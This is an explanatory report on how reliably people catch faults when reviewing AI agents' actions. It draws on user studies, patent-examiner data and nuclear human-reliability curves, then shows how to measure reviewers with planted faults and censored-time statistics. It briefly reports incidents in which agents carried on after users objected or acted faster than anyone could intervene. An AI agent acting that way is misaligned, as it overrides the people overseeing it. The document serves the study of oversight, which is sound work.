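In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the time participants spent made no visible difference to whether they caught errors. With the original display, they spent 19 seconds longer on the errors they caught than on those they missed, a gap well within the noise for groups this small. Everyone had the same time limit, which kept their times close together, so nobody could draw a time-reliability curve from the results or tell how participants would have done with 30 seconds or 20 minutes.

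### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. For two of the six, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. One function was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance, but the agent's code ignored them.

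Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects (61 per cent) unrepaired in the solutions they handed in. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

This is the clearest sign in these studies that longer review goes with fewer missed faults. The link remained strong in a model that allowed for task order and repeated measurements of the same person. But the times cover the whole task, including any repairs, so people who found a defect could have taken longer partly because they had to fix it. The two averages also aren't enough to draw a time-reliability curve, because they show how long people took given the result, and a curve needs the chance of each result given the time.

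Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what people did before handing in their code, which is more informative than the times:

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
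| Recognised the defect but didn't resolve it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced anything that could have revealed the defect. In the refund task, someone could rerun the supplied example for an hour without exposing the defect, but a single test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it. Extra time would have helped these participants only if they had used it for a different check.

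Participants resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first results. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (about 92 and 91 per cent of cases), but recognised far more of the defects in the second. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Success varied even more by defect, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. A single curve fitted to all six tasks would hide most of this variation.

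Recent experience may also affect how closely people look. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task where the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. It would fit the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop looking at them closely.

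Reviewers can also look at the right line and still miss the fault. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion states what must be true at a given point in the code. Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74 per cent of the time and incorrect ones only 49 per cent of the time, with similar confidence. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. These percentages don't show how time affects accuracy, but they suggest that, for some faults, the share reviewers miss however long they take could be large.

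*Confirmation bias* (2025) has a similar gap, because its first study didn't test longer sessions. People questioned a language model about its claims and spent a median of 7 minutes on each question, which the paper acknowledges may have been too short. Many of the successful participants had used targeted questions to find contradictions in the model's claims, which again suggests that how people use their time may matter as much as how long they have.

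### A detection curve from AI reviewers

In the experiment on financial briefs, Lijo also fixed the number of lookups and counted the faults caught at each setting. Every reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each setting had 25 drafts, each with one planted wrong figure, and nine lookups were enough to check every line. The last column is calculated from Lijo's fitted exponential curve, 1 − exp(−lookups / 3.1).

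| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The reviewer found the most faults on the first lookup, because it chose the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. The exponential curve fitted the results only slightly better than a straight line. It is 14 points too high at three lookups, and it never reaches 100 per cent, although a reviewer with only nine lines to check can check them all.

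In a separate part of the experiment, where the reviewer chose how much to check, 36 briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error in all 20 briefs where it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed the error in the other 16, where it looked up no such line. When the stated fault rate was too low, telling the reviewer to treat that rate as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

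For this model and task, a missed fault always meant that the reviewer hadn't looked in the right place. People did worse in Dissanayake's study, where participants failed to recognise the defect in 5 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence of it. The errors in the briefs were planted because the drafting model made none of its own in 140 briefs, and planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. The curve is a useful example of how to vary effort, but its numbers don't apply to human reviewers or translate into minutes of review time.

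### Random time limits on a different task

The nearest human experiment is about pictures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people decided whether an image was real or AI-generated, and the display time was set at random to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or left unlimited. These are the results for AI-generated images at the three middle settings:

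| Display time | AI images mistaken for real ones | AI images that viewers got wrong more often than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 23% | 30% |
| 10 s | 20% | 25% |
| 20 s | 18% | 17% |

Because the times were random, this is good evidence that looking longer improved detection. The results could be used to draw a curve for this task only, and it would be very flat, since looking four times as long removed only about a fifth of the mistakes. By comparison, a lognormal curve with the sigma of 0.7 used for reactor crews would fall from 23 per cent at 5 seconds to 0.3 per cent at 20 seconds.

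With a one-second look, viewers did worse than chance on 43 per cent of the AI images. That share fell to 17 per cent at 20 seconds and stayed there with unlimited time, so some images fooled most people however long they looked. Because a guess between two answers is right half the time, people probably failed to recognise a larger share of images than they got wrong.

Spotting an AI-generated face or landscape is a different task from finding a fault in work already known to be AI-generated. A viewer can take in an image at a glance, while a reviewer of code or payments has to read and may have to open another file to find the evidence.

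*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) also varied how much time people had and when they could use a language model. Performance on a critical-thinking task differed substantially between the time conditions, but participants' own reports hardly changed. This is another reason not to rely on reviewers' own judgment of whether they had enough time. The task didn't measure how many faults people caught, so its results can't be used to draw a time-reliability curve.

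### Faster work with more errors, or fewer

AI help often changes both how long people spend and how well they do, which makes the effect of time hard to isolate. Lijo describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. The GPT-4 group may have made more mistakes because they spent less time, because GPT-4's output misled them, or both.

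*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers who checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant, they were 6 per cent more accurate and spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. They were reviewing court cases, not AI output, but the result shows that a shorter review doesn't have to mean more missed faults if a tool makes the evidence easier to find. The assistant probably moved reviewers to a better time-reliability curve, but the results don't show how reliability changes with review time, either with or without the assistant.

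*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a firm that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of proposed code changes that got at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers.

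That 20 per cent is elapsed time, which includes waiting, so it doesn't show that anyone read the code more carefully. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring. But developers only reverse a change after someone notices a problem, so the study can't show how many faults the reviewers missed. As the workload grew, the firm kept up by letting some work bypass human reviewers, so the completed reviews alone would give too favourable a picture.

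*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 reported failures. In 60 of them, nobody intervened in time, sometimes because the agent acted faster than anyone could reasonably react. Another 42 are classed as failed interventions or handoffs, and in 25 of these the agent carried on although the user had objected. Those users had noticed the problem in time, and a longer review wouldn't have stopped the agent. Incident reports leave out the reviews that worked, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

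### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The largest body of evidence on cutting people's review time is the research Naito cites on US Patent Office examiners. They reviewed applications written long before language models could draft them.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed patent examiners through their promotions and measured how often the same examiners granted patents at each pay grade. Their data covered 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. When the Patent Office promotes an examiner, it expects the examiner to spend 10 to 15 per cent less time on each application. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners shouldn't be getting systematically better applications.

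An examiner who can't give a reason to reject an application has to grant it, so the examination works like a review step where the action goes ahead when time runs out.

The hours below are for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, while the grant rates cover all fields. The rises are measured in percentage points from the lowest grade shown.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
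|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | | |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Across all their models, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that cutting a patent examiner's time roughly in half raises the grant rate by a total of 9 to 19 percentage points. This is a large effect, given that examiners granted 68 per cent of all the applications in the data.

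The last two promotions in the table also give examiners more authority to sign off their own decisions, and less supervision could make them more lenient. At the lower grades, many examiners are promoted within a year, and Frakes and Wasserman (2017) warned the Patent Office that separating the effects of promotion and experience is very difficult there. The promotion from GS-12 to GS-13 largely avoids both problems. At that step, hours fall by 13 per cent and the grant rate rises by 1.8 points. This effect is much smaller than the headline figure but still in the expected direction.

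The examiners' work also points to time as the cause. As examiners were promoted, a smaller share of their rejections were for obviousness, which takes especially long to establish because it means piecing together several earlier inventions. They also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they were searching less. Within a grade, grant rates tended to fall again as examiners gained experience, so the rises after promotion don't look like a steady drift towards leniency.

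The extra grants were probably worse patents on average. Owners, who pay fees to keep a patent in force, were 22 percentage points less likely to renew one after four years if the examiner had granted it at GS-14 instead of GS-7. But later inventors cited the two groups about equally often, and a valid patent can be commercially worthless.

These results come closer to a human time curve than any of the studies of AI output, and they suggest that longer review helps. Converting them into missed faults requires knowing how many applications deserved rejection. If 40 in 100 did (an invented number) and every extra grant were a mistake, a rise of 10.8 points in the grant rate would mean examiners missed an extra 27 per cent of the bad applications. The starting miss rate would still be unknown. Examiners also have far more time than most people reviewing AI output. Even in compound tools, one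 of the simplest fields, the most senior examiners in the table have about ten hours for each application.

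## Where the crew calibration stops applying

Research on human reviewers doesn't yet provide numbers that could replace those from reactor crews. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Anyone who uses a nuclear curve in the meantime should know whether it is likely to overestimate or underestimate reviewers' reliability.

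The NRC's *A Formalized Approach for the Collection of HRA Data* (2014) warns that researchers can often make only limited use of one simulator study's findings in another, because each reflects a particular plant and study design. Applying crew data to a person approving database commands is harder still, because that person differs from a reactor crew much more than two reactor crews differ from each other. Below, a curve is "too hopeful" if reviewers would miss more faults than it predicts, and "too gloomy" if they would miss fewer.

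### An alarm that means trouble

In the simulator, the clock starts with a signal that something is wrong, and in Swain's table the crew is certain to notice a single emergency. In the illustration of 400 actions a day, 99 of every 100 approval requests are sound, so receiving a request is almost no evidence of a fault.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues nearly isolates this difference, because the same people encountered both kinds of fault from the same coding agent. When a fault made the required checks fail, participants saw a comment describing the problem and readily identified it. When the checks passed, they left 61 per cent of the faults in the code. The faults that failed the checks were also cruder (several functions returned nothing), so the missing alarm may not explain the whole gap in detection.

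A reactor fault also tends to become more obvious if nobody deals with it, as levels fall and more alarms sound. All the Halden crews that were misled by faulty gauges recovered later, when the gauges had begun to look wrong. An action awaiting approval, by contrast, doesn't change while the reviewer looks at it. Once the reviewer has read the request, more time yields new evidence only if they look for it, for example by opening another file or running a test.

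For both reasons, the borrowed curve overestimates the reviewer's reliability, especially for long windows, where its estimates depend on symptoms that never appear. It fits better when a failed test or a spending alert triggers the review, because that reviewer, like a crew, already knows something is wrong.

### A crew that shares the diagnosis

The nuclear probabilities describe a whole control-room team, but one person often reviews an AI agent's actions alone. Mitchell and colleagues add that this person is usually also the agent's user, who is trying to get a job done while judging whether each step is safe.

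To estimate roughly how much the missing colleagues could matter, suppose that three crew members work independently and the crew responds as soon as the quickest of them does. The chance that the crew has not yet responded is then the cube of the chance for one member. At 8.6 minutes, the best review time in the illustration, the curve gives 0.018 for the crew, which would mean 0.26 for one person. Real crew members talk to each other and look at the same displays, so they are far from independent and the true gap is smaller. Even part of that gap would raise the expected loss several-fold.

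On the other hand, a crew spends time coordinating, which a lone reviewer doesn't need to do. The median response time from crews could therefore be too long for a lone reviewer, even though the crew-based failure probability is too low.

Sigma also has a different meaning when there is only one reviewer. In *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, Joe and Boring (2014) object that analysts usually treat differences between crews as random. They accept this for well-defined, routine actions, but cite studies in which crews with the same training, procedures and indicators responded differently, especially in complex scenarios. If a sigma of 0.7 came entirely from lasting differences between people, about one reviewer in six would have a personal median above 4 minutes, twice the group's median. An operator who relies on one of these slower reviewers would get that slower curve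 every day. More encouragingly, Joe and Boring conclude that analysts can remove some of the uncertainty by studying what causes lasting differences.

### Procedures that lead to the answer

EPRI designed the HCR/ORE method for actions that a plant's operating procedures dictate. Swain's shortened method, ASEP, is stricter. According to the NRC's 2006 review, it assigns an error probability of 1.0 to an action without a written procedure. That would be too harsh for AI review, because people catch some faults without a procedure, but it shows how little the nuclear analysts thought they could infer from their numbers about a crew without one.

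An emergency procedure specifies which reading to check and the value at which to act. A review checklist is usually much vaguer, and there may be no fixed answer to reach. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed. Mitchell and colleagues describe the shortcuts that experienced developers use instead, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts are quick, so reviewers who use them would look good if judged by response time alone.

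It is less clear that reviewers without procedures are slower. Joe and Boring cite a finding that crews who followed procedures word for word were faster on simple tasks, but crews with more latitude tended to be faster and more accurate on complex ones. So the control-room curve probably underestimates how often reviewers miss faults, and its time estimates could be too high or too low.

Some reviews have a complete rule, such as "block any payment to an account that isn't on this list". The objection mostly disappears in these cases, but there is also much less need for a reviewer, because software can apply the rule.

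### One emergency, or fifty reviews a day

A crew in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong, and deals with one emergency or a small cluster of them. Seven reviewers who share 400 actions a day make about 57 decisions each, and each reviewer encounters a fault about once every two days. If the agent's fault rate falls tenfold, each reviewer encounters one about every 17 working days.

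Repetition should make reviewers faster, so in this respect a crew's median response time may overestimate how long they need. But most of what they practise is approving sound actions. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that both experts and novices stopped properly checking automation that was usually right. Training did little to prevent this, though vigilance recovered when the automation's reliability varied. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment similarly described examining an AI system's work at first, then leaving it to work alone once it seemed to be doing well.

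Ghanem goes further and hypothesizes that, at high volume, people who approve every action catch fewer faults than people who audit a sample of what a tightly limited agent has done. Ghanem says the hypothesis would fail if reviewers kept up their catch rate as the volume rose. It seems plausible for very high volumes, but the monitoring research doesn't show at what volume auditing a sample would start to catch more faults.

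Inattention probably hurts reviewers more than practice helps them, so the control-room curve probably overestimates their reliability. The error is likely to grow as the agent improves, because reviewers then see fewer faults. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a slower version of the same problem, in which people who hand over the work lose the skill to judge it.

### Known accidents and new models

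Plants train their crews on a fairly stable list of accidents. Nobody can write such a list for an AI agent, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, because its makers design it to work in situations they haven't specified. The agent's typical faults may also change when the operator switches to a new model.

Experience with AI agents isn't a substitute for a crew's training. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew the programming language better were better at resolving silent defects, but more experience with agents apparently didn't help.

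The link between an agent's faults and a reviewer's blind spots also affects the cost formula, which multiplies the fault rate by the average chance of a miss. Ghanem sets out what this leaves out. Let b(x) be the chance that the agent makes a fault in action x, and v(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two are otherwise independent, the share of all actions in which a fault gets through is

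E[b(x) × v(x)] = E[b(x)] × E[v(x)] + Cov(b, v)

where E is the average over all actions and the covariance is positive if the same actions are difficult for both.

Suppose half of the actions are routine and half are awkward. The agent makes a fault in 0.2 per cent of routine actions and 1.8 per cent of awkward ones, and the reviewer misses 5 per cent of faults in routine actions and 35 per cent in awkward ones. The averages are 1 per cent and 20 per cent, and multiplying them gives an estimate that faults get through in 0.20 per cent of actions. The correct figure is 0.32 per cent. A test with planted faults spread evenly over the actions would show a miss rate of 20 per cent, but the reviewer would miss 32 per cent of the agent's actual faults.

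Ghanem therefore recommends measuring again after every change of model. A new model's faults could be easier or harder to spot than the old one's, so the old curve may underestimate or overestimate reviewers' reliability. A curve from reactor crews more likely overestimates it, because those crews had practised for their accidents.

The NRC's *General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), the framework behind the IDHEAS-ECA method, suggests which differences matter most. It identifies three conditions that can each push an error probability close to 1: incomplete or unreliable information, an unfamiliar situation and a very complex task. Other conditions usually multiply the probability by some factor. A reviewer can face all three conditions when a new model introduces a silent fault into code the reviewer has never seen.

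### Minutes and seconds

The crews whose data produced the curves mostly took minutes. Even for the less serious events in the Korean records, diagnosis took 4.6 minutes on average. A reviewer may have ten seconds, and at that timescale the borrowed curves differ so much that they do not all err in the same direction.

Swain's failure probability of 1.0 for any window up to a minute is too high for a simple request, because a person can reject a payment to an obviously wrong payee in five seconds. The HCR/ORE formula can give almost any probability, depending on the median response time. With a sigma of 0.7 and a ten-second window, the non-response probability is 0.9998 if the median is 2 minutes and 0.23 if it is 6 seconds. Both medians are invented, and we can't tell from the reactor data which is closer to the true median for reviewers.

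Reading speed sets a firmer limit. At an assumed and fairly brisk pace of four words a second, a reviewer needs 50 seconds to read a 200-word request, so anyone who approves it within ten seconds has read at most 40 words. The NRC notes in IDHEAS-G that people without enough time either don't finish or rush, and that both make errors more likely. Approving takes one click, so a rushed reviewer may well answer in time, but the answer may be wrong.

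### Silence and wrong answers

The two settings differ most in what counts as failure. On a time-reliability curve, a crew fails only if it does not respond in time. The HCR/ORE method, in the NRC's words, "essentially assumes that diagnosis will not fail given enough time". This leaves out what nuclear analysts call errors of commission, which are harmful actions that someone takes after misreading the situation, such as shutting off emergency cooling water that the reactor needs. Approving a faulty AI action is an error of the same kind. Neither Swain's handbook nor ASEP covers such errors, apart from simple slips like turning the wrong switch.

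A reviewer can respond to a faulty action in three ways:

| Reviewer's response | Failure on the curve? | Harm if unanswered actions run? | Harm if unanswered actions are blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks it in time | No | No | No |
| Approves it in time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't answer in time | Yes | Yes | No |

Approving a faulty action is harmful whether unanswered actions are blocked or allowed, and the curve gives no probability for it. If unanswered actions are blocked, a fault can get through only when a reviewer wrongly approves it. Non-response then only causes delay, so an operator would be wrong to read its probability as the chance of a missed fault.

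Control room crews also make quick wrong diagnoses, and among the Korean crews wrong diagnoses outnumbered late ones 11 to 4. But a crew can often correct itself. In IDHEAS-G, the NRC lets analysts credit such a correction only if there is a way back to the point of failure, a cue that reveals the mistake, someone to notice the cue, and enough time left. An irreversible payment fails the first condition, and even if the reviewer could reverse the action, a silent fault may give no cue until it has done its damage.

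### Adding a 20 per cent miss share

An analyst can allow for wrong answers with the time-independent miss share, which no extra time removes. If m is this share and P₀(t) is the curve's non-response probability, the chance of missing a fault is

P(t) = m + (1 − m) × P₀(t)

This has the same algebraic form as the NRC's formula for combining cognitive failure with running out of time, with m in place of the probability of cognitive failure.

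The table applies this to the 400 actions a day, with unanswered actions running by default. The miss shares, like the illustration's other inputs, are invented.

| Time-independent miss share | Best review time | Chance of missing a fault | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 min | 0.018 | $16.62 |
| 5% | 8.5 min | 0.068 | $26.43 |
| 20% | 8.1 min | 0.22 | $55.80 |
| 50% | 7.2 min | 0.52 | $114.16 |

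A miss share of 20 per cent shortens the best review time by only half a minute but more than triples the cost per action. Faults that the reviewer can't recognise cost $40 per action (20 per cent of the $200 average loss without review), however long the review lasts. Extra time still helps with the other 80 per cent of faults, so the point at which another minute of review costs more than it saves hardly changes.

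An operator who didn't know about the miss share would choose a review time of 8.6 minutes, which is close enough to the best time that they would lose only about 8 cents per action. But they would expect to miss one fault in 54 and would actually miss more than one in five. Any action worth between $17 and $56 would look profitable but lose money. A nearly optimal review time is therefore little evidence that the review works.

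Doubling the review time from 8.1 to 16.3 minutes would add about $9 to the cost of each action, while halving the miss share to 10 per cent would save nearly $20, the cost of 13 minutes of a reviewer's time. A display that shows the missing evidence, or a different kind of check, could therefore be a better purchase than more review time, even if it were expensive.

Treating the miss share as constant over time is a simplification. Experiments that the NRC cites in IDHEAS-G support it, since having far more time than a task needed made no difference to error rates. But the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect as on tasks where they didn't, and they might have found some of the remaining defects if they had kept going. The share probably falls a little with time for reviewers who use the time to try a new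 check, and hardly at all for those who reread the same screen.

The effect is worse when unanswered actions are blocked. The earlier figure of $7.30 per action, with a 3.1-minute limit, did not include wrong approvals. If reviewers approve 20 per cent of the faulty actions they answer, the cost at the same limit rises to about $37 per action. Switching the agent off would cost only $9.90 per action, because stopping a sound action costs $10 and 99 per cent of actions are sound. With these numbers, the review step is worth having only if reviewers approve fewer than about 2 per cent of the faulty actions they answer. The operator cannot determine that rate from a curve of response times.

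### What carries over

Comparing the time available with the time required works for any reviewer, regardless of alarms, teams or training, because nobody can judge what they haven't had time to read. Ghanem's ratio of decision window to competent review time relies on the same fact. The timeline behind the comparison also applies to human review of AI outputs.

Scaling by the median is also useful, provided the median comes from the reviewers. It puts a ten-second payment check and a ten-minute code review on one scale. The NRC's 2014 data-collection guide similarly recommends expressing each crew's performance relative to the limit for success, so that analysts can compare plants. Measuring against the limit also shows how close a success came to failure. Two reviewers can both answer within a 60-second window, one with 40 seconds left and the other with 5.

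But a scale based on time can't measure how hard a fault is to recognise. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task and resolved its silent defect in 9 of 12 attempts. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a timetable task, but resolved its defect, a wrong comparison sign that merged back-to-back classes, in only 1 of 12. Scaling would correct for the 40 per cent difference in time but wouldn't explain the ninefold difference in success.

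The lognormal is a reasonable first guess for the distribution of reviewers' response times, because such times are often right-skewed, as the LaSalle crews' were. That supports using it for the middle of the distribution, but not for the extremes, where it was already doubtful for reactor crews.

The distinction between late answers and wrong ones also applies to AI review, and it matters more for a lone reviewer with an "approve" button than it did for the crews. Swain's probabilities for each number of minutes, EPRI's sigmas and the various floors don't apply. They describe trained teams responding to alarms, so an operator has to replace them with measurements of its own reviewers.

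## Measuring a curve for one's own reviewers

An operator can replace the nuclear numbers with its own by hiding known faults among ordinary AI actions and counting how many its reviewers catch in different amounts of time. AI companies have tested their automated monitors this way, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. The method is routine in other fields. The paper notes that US airport security adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

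### Planting the faults

The operator first decides which faults matter and what counts as catching one. It is best to count a blocked output as a catch only if the reviewer also names the fault, because some crews at Halden met a deadline for the wrong reason.

Past incidents and reviewers' objections are good sources of faults to plant. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on scientific code with 65 planted defects in six classes, such as invented values and wrong results. Eleven of them came from objections that a human lead had raised during real work. The test also included 69 changes with no defect. A trial of human reviewers needs items without faults too, because a reviewer who blocks everything will catch every fault.

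The list should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Seven of the errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions.

Each item, sound or faulty, then gets a randomly assigned time limit, because the times reviewers choose for themselves are weak evidence of how much time helps. The shortest limit should be hard to meet, so that some reviews fail. Massaiu (2014), in *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators*, recalls simulator studies from the late 1980s that recorded no significant deviations in 1,600 opportunities. That result indicates a low failure rate but doesn't show how time affects it.

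Suppose the operator with 400 actions a day copies 6,000 past actions that an audit found sound, and plants a fault in 60 of them. That matches the agent's fault rate of 1 per cent. For whole sessions at a time, reviewers see only copies in their usual queue. The copies can't execute, so a missed fault does no harm. Twenty faults fall under each of three limits:

| Time limit | Fault blocked | Fault approved | No answer in time | Share missed |
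|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 6 | 1 | 13 | 0.70 |
| 5 min | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 15 min | 16 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |

For every item, the operator records the reviewer, the answer and the time the review took. The 20 unanswered reviews stay in the data as censored times, meaning the operator knows only that they would have taken longer than the limit.

### Ranked times and unfinished reviews

The simplest curve is the ranked estimate that Jung and Lee used for Korean crews, in which the i-th shortest of n response times gets a non-response probability of 1 − i/(n + 1). For the 15-minute limit, n is 20, including the four faults that nobody caught. The first catch gets 20/21, or 0.95, and the sixteenth gets 5/21, or 0.24.

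Leaving out the uncaught faults would make reviewers look much faster than they are. Ranking only the six faults caught under the two-minute limit would give a median time below two minutes, even though reviewers missed 70 per cent of the faults under that limit.

The estimate can't go below 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.008 for the 125 Korean times and 0.048 for 20 faults. Any smaller value has to come from a fitted curve, so it depends on the shape assumed for that curve.

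Ranking review times doesn't work when the reviews had different time limits, because nobody knows where a review cut off at two minutes belongs among those that ran to 15. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies together the shares of faults left uncaught at each step and drops each fault once its time limit has passed. In the invented trial, reviewers caught 17 of the 60 faults in the first two minutes. Of the 29 uncaught faults with longer limits, they caught 13 by minute 5. Of the eight still uncaught with limits beyond five minutes, they caught four by minute 15.

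Share uncaught at 15 minutes = (43/60) × (16/29) × (4/8) = 0.20

This combination assumes that reviewers work at the same pace whatever their time limit, which the operator can check. In the first two minutes, reviewers with longer limits caught 11 of 40 faults (28 per cent) and those with a two-minute limit caught 6 of 20 (30 per cent), so there is no sign that the short limit made them rush. If the two figures had differed clearly, the operator should have used only the share of faults missed under each limit.

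### Fitting a curve with a floor

To estimate the chance of a miss between and beyond the tested limits, the analyst fits the lognormal curve with the time-independent miss share, m, as a floor:

P(miss by t) = m + (1 − m)[1 − Φ( ln(t / T½) / σ )]

Here T½ and σ describe only the faults that reviewers would eventually catch. Medical statisticians call this a mixture cure model and use it when some patients will never relapse.

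The three results are enough to work out the three parameters by hand. The longest limit mostly determines m, since few reviewers are still working by then. The analyst tries a value of m, divides the share caught under each limit by 1 − m, and looks up the matching point on the normal distribution. With m = 0.162:

| Time limit | Share caught | Divided by 0.838 | Point on the normal distribution |
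|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 0.30 | 0.358 | −0.364 |
| 5 min | 0.60 | 0.716 | 0.571 |
| 15 min | 0.80 | 0.955 | 1.692 |

The first two rows determine the spread and the median:

σ = ln(5/2) / (0.571 + 0.364) = 0.98

T½ = 2 × exp(0.364 × 0.98) = 2.86 minutes

With these values, the curve gives ln(15/2.86)/0.98 = 1.69 at 15 minutes, which matches the last row. The analyst adjusts m until the curve matches this row.

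Statistical software can also use the exact time of each catch to find the parameters that make the whole set of results most probable. A catch at time t contributes a factor of (1 − m) × f(t) to the likelihood, where f is the lognormal density, and an uncaught fault contributes a factor of P(miss by its limit).

The lognormal shape is still an assumption, so the analyst should compare the fitted curve with the Kaplan–Meier steps. In *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Yang, Boring and Park (2025) tested 13 distributions on the times that students and professional operators took for small tasks in simplified reactor simulators. In one simulated tube rupture, the lognormal was compatible with the data for three of five kinds of task among students, but only one of five among professionals. None of the 13 distributions fitted either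 group's times for looking up information.

### Why a wrong approval isn't a late answer

When a reviewer approves a faulty action after one minute, the review is complete. An analyst who records it as cut off at one minute assumes that the reviewer would have kept looking and had the same chance of finding the fault as reviewers who were still working.

The error can be large. Suppose the three wrong approvals under the 15-minute limit all came before anyone had blocked a fault. If the analyst treats them as cut off, they drop out of the calculation, leaving 16 catches among 17 faults and a miss rate of 6 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent. Counting each wrong approval as uncaught until its time limit, as the calculations above do, avoids this error.

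*No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) shows the same mistake in medical data. Of 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. Patients over 30 were much more likely to die before they could relapse. Treating all 343 deaths as loss to follow-up overestimated relapse and made patients over 30 look slightly more likely to be cured.

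Wrong approvals also help show whether the curve has a floor. A lognormal with no floor, a median of 4.0 minutes and a sigma of 1.5 gives miss rates of 0.68, 0.44 and 0.19 at the three limits, which is about as close a match as anyone could expect from 60 faults. But it predicts that reviewers with an hour would miss only 4 per cent of faults, while the curve with a floor predicts 16 per cent. The miss rates alone don't show which curve is right. Three of the four misses at 15 minutes were wrong approvals, which is better evidence because a longer limit would not have changed them unless it made reviewers work differently.

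A flat stretch in the data is weaker evidence of a floor. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 cases that all eventually have the event, at a rate that rises and falls. The true floor was zero, but standard tests confirmed one of about 55 per cent, and still confirmed one of about 25 per cent when they followed the same cases for longer. Reviewers might produce a similar pattern if they read the request, find nothing for several minutes, and then run a test that exposes the fault.

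The longest limit therefore has to be long enough, because stopping too early overestimates the floor, as Yuen and Musta (2026) warn in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*. They suggest that a study is long enough in practice if less than, say, 1 per cent of the eventual events would come after it ends. In the invented trial, 4.5 per cent of the catchable faults are still uncaught at 15 minutes, so by this standard the longest limit should have been about 28 minutes.

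### From 60 faults to a price

The fitted curve can replace the borrowed one in the cost formula. The invented costs stay the same, at $1.50 per reviewer-minute and an average loss of $200 per action without review.

| Review time | Chance of missing a fault | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 0.70 | $143.00 |
| 5 min | 0.40 | $87.50 |
| 8.6 min | 0.27 | $67.20 |
| 13.3 min | 0.21 | $62.10 |
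| 15 min | 0.20 | $62.50 |

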